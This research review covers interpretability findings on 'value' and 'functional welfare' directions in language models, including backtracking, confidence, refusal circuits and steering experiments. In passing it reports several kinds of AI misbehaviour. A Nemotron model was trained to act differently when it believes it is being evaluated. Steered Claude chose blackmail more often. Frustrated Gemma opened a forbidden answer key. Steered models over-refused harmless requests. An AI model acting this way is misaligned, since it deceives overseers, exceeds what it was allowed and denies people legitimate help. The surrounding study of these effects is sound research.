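The axis separated words after the decisive point from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22, on 25 criteria that were not used to build it. Most of the later experiments use layer 21. But this result may not reflect expected success. The words after the dash always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position would also do well on new criteria. The player has also stated the right criterion before the paragraph begins, so its expectation of success should be high on both sides of the dash. At the dash, the player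 meets the requirement, so the axis could reflect having done what was asked more than expecting to do it. Only tests on other material can show whether it measures anything broader.

### Readings on maths problems and code

The first such test used 455 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. After Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, Jiang and colleagues added the question "Do you think your answer is correct?" and filled in the reply themselves. The projection was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the order reversed, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. The difference also cannot be due to position, since "yes" and "no" occupied the same place in the text.

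Projections onto the axis also predicted the model's confidence before it replied. Jiang and colleagues sampled the reply 100 times for each problem and counted the model as confident if more than half of its yes-or-no answers were "yes". The average projection onto the axis over the ten tokens before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75.

These results concern the model's stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the projection was higher for correct solutions, although AIME answers are whole numbers that a program can check. They also do not report the most direct test of whether the name "value axis" fits, which would be to let the model finish each partial solution several times and compare the share of successes with the projection.

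The projection did fall with backtracking. Jiang and colleagues generated ten solutions to each AIME problem, and 1,584 of the 4,550 solutions contained at least one phrase such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Let me recheck". These solutions had lower average projections than the rest. Because they also tended to be longer, the researchers compared the two groups at matching positions, in bands of 500 tokens. Within a solution, the projection dropped sharply just before the phrase.

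For code, they took 225 correct solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and compared each with four altered versions: one with bugs introduced by GPT-4, one with syntax errors, one with its lines shuffled, and one with single letters for variable names. The correct version tended to have the higher projection in all four comparisons. The gap, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 1.05 for shuffled lines, 0.69 for obscured names, and smaller for bugs and syntax errors.

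This ordering fits poorly with the idea that the axis measures expected success. Obscure variable names lowered the projection more than bugs did, even though a program works just as well when its variables are called *a* and *b*, while a bug can make it fail every test. Jiang and colleagues point out that a buggy program looks much like the original, which makes the difference hard to detect. That plausibly explains the weak effect of bugs, but not the strong effect of harmless renaming. The axis seems to respond partly to whether code looks like good code.

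### Steering confidence, backtracking and explanation

Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 400 partly finished AIME solutions and asked whether each would reach the correct answer. Steering towards high value made "yes" more common, and steering towards low value made it less common. With the inverted question, the effects swapped. In a second experiment, they steered every token while the model wrote ten solutions to each problem. High-value steering reduced the share of solutions that contained a backtracking phrase, and low-value steering increased it. (The number of problems is 425 in the paper's text and 455 in the figure caption.)

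Jiang and colleagues did not compare these effects with those of random vectors of the same length. Some of the extra backtracking might come just from disturbing the activations. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that adding random noise to the activations of a different reasoning model made it write "Wait" more often. But noise would not also make backtracking rarer when the steering vector's sign is reversed, or shift the answers to the two confidence questions in opposite directions. The effects also had the expected signs at several other layers, including 23 and 24, after Jiang and colleagues excluded steering strengths that made more than half of the output unusable.

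On the LeetCode problems, high-value steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments and fewer type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. Low-value steering produced long programs with rambling comments. In one published example, the task is to determine whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. With low-value steering, the model wrote a ten-line comment about its reasoning. Without steering, it left out the commentary but kept the type hints. With high-value steering, it dropped the type hints too, which made the program look more assured. All three programs are wrong, because each returns False for turning "21" into "12", which takes a single sort.

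One example can't show how often this happens, and Jiang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the steered model in the main text or appendices. They also didn't test refusals or factual hallucination. Their steering results therefore show that the axis affects how confidently the model proceeds, but they don't show whether its answers become better or worse.

The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from a different direction in larger models. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. At each point where a model proposed an answer, they asked it for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. Weak steering towards high confidence, applied to the whole solution,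 shortened solutions by 8% to 20% on average over five benchmarks, and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On the 2026 AIME, accuracy was:

| Model | No steering | Steered throughout | Steered after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 80.8% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.7% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 63.3% | 60.8% | 58.3% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes a model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped. The results for Olmo and Qwen fit this, since their scores fell less when steering began late, but the third model did worse when steering was delayed. The samples are also small. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so with four attempts at each, Olmo's five-point fall amounts to six fewer correct solutions.

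### How training changes the readings

Jiang and colleagues tested whether training can change what the axis measures. They used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular target word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five items. Training raised the average rate at which the models chose their target word from 27% to 88%. The researchers then put each option in turn into the model's reply and compared the projections onto the axis. The target word had the highest projection in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

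The training objective does not refer to the axis, so this shift was a side effect. It appeared in 44 of the 50 models and carried over to ordinary sentences that contained the word. After training, the models chose the preferred word almost nine times in ten, but it ranked highest in just over a third of trials, so the axis is at best a partial guide to what a model has learned to prefer. Training ten models to avoid a word had a smaller effect. That word ranked lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

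The preference also affected unrelated coding tasks. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to solve the LeetCode problems using the preferred word in function and variable names, the programs became shorter, with fewer comments and type hints, as they had under high-value steering. Other words had little effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid made its programs longer. If the shorter programs reflect higher confidence, then training can attach confidence to a feature that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, such as the word "vase" in a variable name.

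Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also raised the projection for answers to unseen questions from the same benchmark, but not for a separate set of maths problems. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence in a domain where the model has become more capable, but they do not report how much its accuracy improved. Greater familiarity with the style of the answers could also raise the projection.

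They also measured projections for about 57,000 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses. They took each measurement at the last token before the reply, where many in-advance correctness signals are also measured. The highest projections were mostly for narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage and returning it in a fixed format. Extraction tasks made up 33% of the top quarter of prompts and none of the bottom quarter. The prompts with the lowest projections included "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?", but also a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*.

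The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B showed almost none of these patterns on the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that post-training produced them, which is plausible because developers often train assistants to be careful with political questions. However, the researchers built the axis from the post-trained model and applied it unchanged to the pretrained one. If the two models represent value along somewhat different directions, the pretrained model's readings would vary little regardless of what it represented.

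The last case is a version of Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B that other researchers had trained to behave differently during evaluations. It had learned from invented documents that a company called Wood Labs tests AI models, and it wrote type hints in its code when it treated a prompt as an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built a new axis for the original Nemotron model and gave both versions 50 coding questions. Some prompts mentioned access to Wood Labs, and others presented the model as already deployed. The two kinds of prompt had similar projections on the axis in the original model, but the Wood Labs prompts scored higher in the trained one, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.7. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluations with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success.

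### Expected success, or something simpler?

After DPO training, the preferred word's projection on the value axis rose when the word was in the model's reply, but hardly at all when it was in the user's prompt, so the axis does not merely track pleasant or approved words wherever they appear. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the *boundary axis*, from the same games by comparing the paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph before it. The preferred word's projection on this axis rose in both places. Steering the word within the prompt along the boundary axis also made the original model choose it more often (44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%), while steering along the value axis did not. The boundary axis looks more like a general sense of what is good, while the value axis looks more like an assessment of the model's own response.

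Jiang and colleagues also converted the value axis directly into token scores, a technique known as the *logit lens*. They describe many of the 30 highest-scoring tokens as positive encouragement, but the list offers little support for any particular reading of the axis. It includes Chinese expressions for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the top two tokens mean "other issues" and "omission", and "again" and "next time" also appear.

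Task clarity is a more serious alternative explanation. It would explain the high scores of extraction requests, the results for the Wood Labs prompts, and perhaps the effect of obscure variable names. It would also explain the *Swan Lake* result, since a short synopsis is an easy task with no single right result. Clarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the projection also changed within a single solution, while the task stayed the same. But clarity and expected success are hard to separate in readings taken before the reply, because clear tasks are often easy. Prompts that are clear but nearly impossible, such as multiplying two 40-digit numbers without any working, would help separate them. These prompts should score high if the axis tracks clarity and low if it tracks expected success.

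The hardest alternative to exclude is that the axis sets how readily the model carries on with what it is doing, whatever its prospects. That would explain why steering changes backtracking and the amount of explanation. It fits less well with the measurements on code, where the model only processed finished programs, though a tendency to persist could also depend on how good the text looks. The two interpretations differ most clearly when a model persists without expecting to succeed. Cheng and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sometimes end by remarking that they have spent long enough and will go with the answer they have. A low projection onto the axis at that point would favour expected success, and a high one would favour persistence.

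Steering also does not show that the model normally relies on the axis. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related direction for good and bad outcomes in a maze game. Steering a smaller Qwen model along this direction changed its moves, but removing the direction barely changed its ordinary response to good and bad news. Jiang and colleagues did not try removing the value axis, so their claim that the model uses it to decide whether to change course goes beyond their evidence. On present evidence, the axis is best described as tracking the model's confidence in its own response so far. Whether that confidence follows the real chance of success has not yet been measured.

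### Other causes of changing course

A model might change course for reasons other than a fall in expected success. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues studied smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 500 pieces of reasoning, and derived separate directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. Adding a direction generally made the corresponding behaviour more common. Most of the directions were distinct, which suggests that voicing doubt and dropping an approach can each happen without the other.

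Ward and colleagues looked for the causes of backtracking slightly earlier in the text. The most effective activations for building a direction came from 8 to 13 tokens before the change of course, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They could also compute the direction from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that developers had trained further to make the reasoning model. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack but not Llama itself, so reasoning training appears to have given an existing representation a new role. The direction did not work by making the word "wait" more likely. It also poorly predicted when the model would backtrack unprompted, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers.

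In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) split the activations of the same reasoning model into 32,768 features, each active only some of the time, and examined the 50 that most raised the chance that "wait" came next and the 50 that most lowered it. Depending on the feature, steering made the model return to its first approach, repeat that it did not know, recall irrelevant facts or finish with an answer. On 100 maths problems, three of the features left accuracy near its usual 81%, while the one that prompted irrelevant recall cut it to 61%. All four made the solutions longer, so longer reasoning does not necessarily improve accuracy.

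Backtracking phrases are also an imperfect measure of backtracking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" that reopen a problem from uses that double-check a solution the model has already reached. Double-checking may be very common. Cheng and colleagues found that 84% to 89% of solutions contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before they stopped. Jiang and colleagues counted a solution as backtracking if it contained even one "Hmm", so some of the changes they observed may have been in checking or style rather than in backtracking.

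Cheng and colleagues also show that backtracking can change while confidence stays much the same. Besides their confidence direction, they built a commitment direction, almost at right angles to it, by comparing a model's final proposal of an answer with its earlier ones. Steering along either direction was about equally effective at raising and lowering the chance that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But". However, switching between negative and positive steering moved the rating on the 0-to-9 confidence scale by 4.3 to 6.1 points along the confidence direction, and by only 0.6 to 1.2 along the commitment direction. By itself, a drop in "waits" under steering is therefore weak evidence of higher confidence. The evidence for the value axis is stronger because steering along it also changed stated confidence, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare it with any of the earlier backtracking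 directions.

A model may also change course because it has gone off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday subjects while steering it towards unrelated ones. In one case, the model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. It restarted in 7.4% of responses, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Without steering, the models tested never restarted in 7,892 trials. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the restart rate to 31.7%.

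McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between responses that matched their prompts and responses that did not. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of responses with restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing comparable random features did not reduce successful restarts. They first called these features off-topic detectors but later dropped the name because about half were more active when the response was on topic.

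They also copied the opening of off-topic responses into the same model and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model did not need to detect the steering itself. The fall in the value axis just before "Wait" may also be caused by something in the text, such as a line of working that contradicts an earlier one.

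## The functional welfare axis: a wider signal of how well things are going

The games used to build the value axis describe success and failure in words, with a stated criterion and a running score, so the resulting direction might depend on how people write about winning and losing. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) removed such cues as far as they could. They trained language models to walk through a maze of unremarkable symbols, some rewarded and some punished, and compared the activations for the two outcomes. Steering along the direction they found also affected the models outside the maze. It changed how confident they were in their answers to factual questions, how often they backtracked, how negatively they described themselves, and how often they refused harmless requests.

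Han and colleagues call this direction a *functional welfare axis*, where functional welfare means a model's estimate of how well things are going for it, judged by its own goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to behaviour, and they do not claim that a model experiences anything. Functional welfare is broader than value as Jiang and colleagues define it, which is about the prospects of one strategy.

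### A maze of rulers, card indexes and receipts

Each tile in the maze shows one of three emoji. A triangular ruler earns a reward, a card index brings a penalty, and a receipt brings a much smaller penalty. Han and colleagues call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names. Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, a replication built on the original code, lists the rewards as +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 for Path. A detour over 50 Path tiles therefore loses 5 points, much less than the 20 gained by reaching Gold.

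*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of research on emotion-like states in models, describes the game. At each turn, the prompt gives the model its coordinates and the emoji to its north, east, south and west, and the model replies with a single letter. Tiles turn into Mold once the model has visited them, so it cannot retrace its steps. Han and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning.

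They then averaged the model's activations separately for runs that ended on Gold, Mold and Path, reading them at the final move. If *g*, *m* and *p* are the three averages, the vectors are

Gold vector = *g* − (*m* + *p*)/2

Mold vector = *m* − (*g* + *p*)/2.

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose *g* is (4, 1), *m* is (−4, 1) and *p* is (0, −1). The Gold vector is then (6, 1) and the Mold vector is (−6, 1). Their cosine is −35/37, or about −0.95, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The real vectors were also nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.85. This suggests that the model represents "leads to Gold" and "leads to Mold" as two ends of a single scale rather than as two unrelated facts.

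### Are the vectors opposite by construction?

A reader of Han's forum summary, also titled *How's it going?*, asked why the comparison groups include runs that end on Path. Han replied that the test would not be meaningful without them, because the vectors for only two groups would be *g* − *m* and *m* − *g*, which are opposite by definition. Han added that the Path average lies somewhere between the other two, although the three averages form a triangle more than a straight line.

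Pooling two groups still pushes the vectors towards opposite directions. If the three averages were equally far apart, as they might be for three unrelated symbols, they would form an equilateral triangle. Each pooled vector would point from the triangle's centre towards one corner, so any two would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. The cosine of −0.85 should therefore be compared with −0.5 rather than zero.

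Han also reports a version that compares Gold with Path alone, and the vectors were still nearly opposite. This is a much harder test because three equally distant averages would give a cosine of +0.5 if both vectors start from Path, since the sides of an equilateral triangle meet at 60 degrees. In the toy model, the vectors become (4, 2) and (−4, 2), with a cosine of −0.6. The single scale in the original experiment is therefore not just a product of the pooling.

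Africa's replication gives more mixed results:

| Model | Training steps | Cosine between Gold and Mold vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 375 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | +0.09 |

The Llama model never mastered the maze, and Qwen3-14B had a positive cosine early in training. Africa concludes that the axis appears in models that learn the task. The two Qwen3-14B readings are the best support for this, because they come from the same model at different stages. The Llama result comes from only one failed run and could have other causes.

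The cosine for Qwen3-4B is close to the −0.5 that three unrelated averages would give, so it is weak evidence of a single scale on its own, but Africa also reports that the vectors from this replication steer sentiment and other behaviour outside the maze. All four cosines are averages over the late layers. In early layers the cosine was strongly negative for every model, which Africa attributes to Gold and Mold being different emoji.

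### A direction that was there before the maze

To test whether the effects came from the ruler emoji having better associations than the card index emoji, Han and colleagues swapped the rewards between the two and trained again, and the effects reappeared. They also appeared in other model families and sizes, with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training changed all of a model's weights or only a small added set.

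The most informative control used models that had not been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues took the vectors from a maze-trained model and added them to the activations of the same model before its maze training. The steering had the same kinds of effect, and it also worked in models that had only been through pretraining. But when they computed Gold and Mold vectors from the model's own maze runs before maze training, those vectors showed little of this structure. They conclude that maze training linked the maze's outcomes to an axis that already existed.

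The effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Learning the task may therefore matter more than receiving rewards, although the paper describes the effects as a result of reinforcement learning.

### Four steering tests

Han and colleagues steered models with the two vectors on tasks that had nothing to do with the maze. Adding the Mold vector had these effects, and adding the Gold vector had the opposite ones:

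| Task | What they measured | Effect of the Mold vector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's own state and the maze emoji | Sentiment of the answers, as rated by a language model | More negative |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | Backtracking | More frequent |
| Factual questions (MMLU and SimpleQA-Verified) | Confidence in the model's proposed answer | Lower |
| Harmless requests that may look harmful (OR-Bench) | Refusals | More frequent |

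The extra backtracking happened without careful checking. Williams quotes a steered model that repeatedly announces a mistake, starts to recalculate, interrupts itself and finally writes "Wait — I don't know." The model kept rejecting its own steps without finding anything wrong with them, whereas a more cautious model would find a specific error and fix it.

For the factual questions, Han and colleagues measured only confidence. After the model proposed an answer, they asked it whether that answer was correct, allowing only "True" or "False" as a reply. They calculated the confidence score from the probabilities of those two words. If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the model puts three times as much probability on its answer being correct as on its being wrong.

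This experiment is evidence about stated confidence, not hallucination, because the score doesn't count false answers or how often the model tried to answer. Suppose a model gives 15 June as someone's birthday when the right date is in autumn. If the Mold vector lowers the probability of "True" from 0.7 to 0.3, the model's assessment becomes more accurate, but the date it gave is still false. If the same steering also lowers "True" for right answers, the model has become less confident without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

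The result for harmless requests is clearer because Han and colleagues counted the model's refusals. Additional refusals of harmless requests are over-refusals, which make the model less useful. Lowering this signal therefore does not simply make a model more honest about what it does not know, since refusing a harmless request may be unrelated to missing knowledge.

### Readings on right and wrong answers

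Han and colleagues call a direction a welfare axis only if steering along it changes behaviour and it also tracks how well things are going. Readings along the direction followed whether a run ended on Gold or Mold in trained models but not in untrained ones, as one would expect if the emoji had no meaning before training. On maths and MMLU questions, activations pointed further towards Gold for correct answers and further towards Mold for incorrect ones.

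Correct answers also tended to score higher on the axis than incorrect ones when the model had similar confidence in both, for example when it rated both between 80% and 90% likely to be right. Han and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks more than confidence.

Williams reports that Han and colleagues told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" after each GSM8K answer and took the reading immediately after this feedback. These readings can show that the axis responds to good and bad news, but not that the model could have predicted the result. It would also be unsurprising if they differed between right and wrong answers at the same level of confidence, because the feedback gave the model information it lacked when it rated itself.

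The maze has a similar problem. The prompt shows the neighbouring tiles, so when the model chooses to step onto Gold, the outcome is already certain. Williams therefore thinks that if the axis represents value at all, it represents the value of outcomes the model has reached or is about to reach. Expectation of success, as this report uses the term, requires a prediction, so a better test would read the axis several moves before Gold comes into view, or after the model answers a maths question but before it gets any feedback.

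An estimate of how well things are going should also vary by degree. A run that reaches Gold after five steps earns more reward than one that wanders for fifty, but the vectors come from comparing final tiles. The forum reader asked whether they also track a run's total reward. Han did not know, but expected them to separate high-reward runs from low-reward ones.

### From four behaviours to one estimate

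The case for calling this direction a welfare axis can be set out as an argument:

1. Steering along the axis changes sentiment, stated confidence, backtracking and refusals together.
2. These are the changes one would expect if the model had come to estimate that it was doing better or worse.
3. The axis also responds to real outcomes, both in the maze and on questions with right and wrong answers.
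4. The effects do not depend on a particular emoji, model or training method.
5. The best explanation is that the axis represents the model's estimate of how well it is doing, relative to its goals.

The experiments support the claims about steering, outcomes and controls reasonably well. They give weaker evidence that the pattern of behaviour comes from an estimate of success, because other internal states could also produce it.

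One such state is plain confidence. A model that doubts its answers will rate them lower and recheck its reasoning, and it may also be more hesitant about requests that look risky. Han and colleagues' comparison within confidence bands is meant to exclude this explanation, but equal stated confidence does not guarantee equal internal confidence, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B showed. The axis could therefore be tracking internal confidence that the model's "True" or "False" does not fully reflect. Plain confidence is a weaker explanation for why steering changed the sentiment of the model's answers about its own state.

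Adding the Mold vector made the model prefer "False" to "True", write "no" in the middle of a calculation, decline requests and speak gloomily about itself. A general push towards negative words could produce all of these effects, and it is a simpler explanation than an estimate of success. When Han and colleagues converted the Mold vector into token scores, it favoured words for failure and impossibility, which fits their reading a little better than a push towards everything negative. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by inverting the question, as Jiang and colleagues did, and asking whether the answer is *incorrect*. If the Mold vector still made the negative reply more likely, it would be affecting the model's choice of words more than its judgement of its answer.

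Other research shows that different negative directions have different effects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which steering along a "pain" direction made models choose harmful actions in 25% to 75% of trials, up from at most 4%. Steering along a "fear" direction at the same strength had no such effect. If both directions were only a general push towards negativity, their effects would have been more similar.

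### Emotional valence as a rival

The closest rival to functional welfare is emotional valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Williams compares Han and colleagues' work with a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it processed short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average over the other emotions' stories. The main direction along which these vectors varied correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

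When Han and colleagues compared their axis with this kind of valence direction, Gold fell on the pleasant side and Mold on the unpleasant side. Vectors from untrained models did not divide this way. But the cosine between the welfare axis and the valence direction was only 0.12. The overlap is probably real, because random directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. But it is small, since only about 1.4% of the welfare axis's squared length lies along the valence direction.

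Valence can also fail to match progress towards a goal. Williams gives the examples of a chess player who calmly follows the state of a game and of someone who grows more anxious as a goal gets closer. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, steering Claude towards desperation raised the rate at which it chose blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. Steering it towards either happiness or sadness lowered the rate, so valence alone did not determine what the model did.

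These results make it unlikely that the welfare axis is just the valence direction, but they don't settle whether the axis concerns the model itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion representations for itself, for users and for characters in stories. An estimate of the model's own progress should respond more to the model's successes and failures than to anyone else's. Williams suggests measuring the welfare axis while a model watches someone else attempt a task. If another solver's failure moved the axis as much as the model's own failure does, the axis would be tracking whether things are going well for somebody, not specifically for the model.

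The phrase "relative to its goals" raises a related doubt. The forum reader asked whether a trained model regards itself as seeking Gold. Han thought it probably did not, because it did not seem to "like" the Gold emoji outside the maze, but Han had not studied the question rigorously. The experiments show that Gold counted as a good outcome within the maze. This is a weaker sense of "goal" than the everyday one, but it may be enough for a signal that tracks success.

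### What happens when a model fails without steering

Steering is artificial, and ordinary failure might not move a model along the same axis. Jhaveri, Africa and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B by rejecting its answers over several turns. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, a language model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply at 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations without rejection. Readings from the replicated welfare axis and emotion probes, and scores on a mood questionnaire, also shifted towards distress.

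The indicators responded most strongly to different situations. The frustration rating and the welfare axis changed most when the researchers rejected answers to ordinary requests, but the questionnaire changed most when another model argued with Gemma and kept changing its criteria. A probe for desperation peaked in conversations with a user in crisis, where nobody rejected any answers. Jhaveri and colleagues interpret this as a family of related states, which fits poorly with the idea that a single estimate underlies every indicator.

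Rejection also made Gemma misbehave more often. Across several tests that gave it the chance, Gemma misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Higher readings on the frustration and desperation probes just beforehand predicted misbehaviour, and each standard deviation went with about 30% higher odds. However, steering Gemma towards desperation lowered the misbehaviour rate by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering with a random vector of equal length. The steering was weak, so this result neither supports a causal role for desperation nor rules one out. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

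### Can researchers steer their way to the result they want?

Another forum commenter objected more generally that researchers can choose a measure of welfare that suits a model, and can also change the model until it satisfies the measure. On this view, Han and colleagues' sentiment and backtracking results show only that steering can produce the behaviour that counts as high or low welfare.

Jhaveri and colleagues answer that functional welfare doesn't require a hidden feeling behind the measurements, because the term is useful only if it helps explain and predict behaviour. They propose checking whether several independent measures change together, and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour in new situations. They say that training has changed a model's functional welfare if it changes all the relevant behaviour together, but that if it changes only the tone of the model's replies,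 there was no robust state to begin with.

This answer is reasonable, although their own results for Gemma passed both checks only in part. The objection is also weaker against the narrower claim that the axis tracks success. Researchers can mark a maths answer without measuring welfare, so they can check the axis against something outside the model.

The objection does point to a practical difficulty. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a forum post that builds on the same work, argues that pushing an axis upwards is risky if it both registers failure and shapes the response to it, because a failing model might begin to process failure as success. Jhaveri and colleagues' training experiments partly support this worry. Training Gemma towards a joyful character reduced its frustration after rejection, but also cut the share of planted errors it caught from 40.5% to 24.5%.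 This damage was avoidable, since fine-tuning Gemma on its own correct solutions, calmly narrated, together with practice at finding and fixing mistakes, also reduced frustration and slightly increased how often it repaired faulty reasoning.

### The unmeasured angle with the value axis

Steering a model downwards along either the functional welfare axis or the value axis lowers its confidence in its answers and increases backtracking, and Williams describes the two as similar states. Nobody appears to have published the angle between the two axes. The main vectors come from different models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, so to measure it a researcher would first have to build both directions in one model.

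Including the boundary axis of Jiang and colleagues would also be useful, because it too comes from a contrast between good and bad outcomes. If the welfare axis were closer to the boundary axis than to the value axis, that would suggest it mainly reflects success and failure once they are known. The opposite result would strengthen the case for treating it as an expectation of success.

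## Why a model declines: missing knowledge, expected failure and forbidden content

Han and colleagues found that steering models towards low functional welfare made them refuse more harmless requests, and steering them towards high welfare made them refuse fewer. This suggests that refusals in general reflect an expectation of failure, but models decline for at least five reasons, and this explanation fits some of them much better than others.

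| Reason for declining | Example | Could an expectation of failure explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" (an unfamiliar name) | Yes, because any sport it names will probably be wrong |
| The question has no answer | "Who was king of France in 1950?" | Partly, because every name is wrong but pointing out the mistake is not |
| The task is beyond the model | "What is the cosine of 23,423?" (without a calculator) | Yes, because any attempt will probably fail |
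| The request is disallowed | "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia" (the mixture gives off a toxic gas) | Only if success means approval, because the model could easily write the text |
| The request only looks disallowed | "How do I make a realistic prop knife for a play?" | Only if the model wrongly expects disapproval, or if general doubt makes it more cautious |

Missing facts, unanswerable questions and impossible tasks call for abstention, while requests that are or seem disallowed lead to refusal.

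For disallowed requests, "refusal is expected failure" must mean that the model expects *compliance* to fail. Suppose training gives 1 point for refusing to write the bleach advertisement and 0 for writing it, and the model refuses 98 times in 100. The value of the situation, as reinforcement learning defines it, is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Only the value of complying is low. A signal that tracked the value of the whole situation would therefore be high just before a well-practised refusal.

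### The default "can't answer" state in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an abstention. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation built from 30 million features, each active only on certain kinds of text. They diagrammed which features raised or lowered which others, then checked the diagrams by turning features up or down in the original model.

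Outside the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. Features that are active on almost any user's question switch on a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
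2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this push. They too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features.
4. With the apology suppressed, other features push the model to name a sport, and it answers "Basketball".

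To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chat format adds 5 to "can't answer", an unfamiliar name adds 3, and the model declines if the total is above 4. A question about Michael Batkin totals 8, so the model declines. With Michael Jordan, the name adds nothing and its known-person features subtract 10, so the total is −5 and the model answers.

If a name is familiar enough to subtract 3 units, the total is 2 and the model answers, even if it lacks the particular fact it needs. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features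 strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined.

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of the team, the model said it could not confidently name one, but it invented one when they turned up the known-answer features. The same change made it answer the Batkin question with apparently random sports, including chess.

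Other interventions fitted the account less well. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Michael Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes.

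The circuit seems to respond to how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model will answer correctly. Familiarity and accuracy usually go together, since models tend to have more facts about famous people. They diverge on the Karpathy question, as they did on A. A. Milne's birth year in experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

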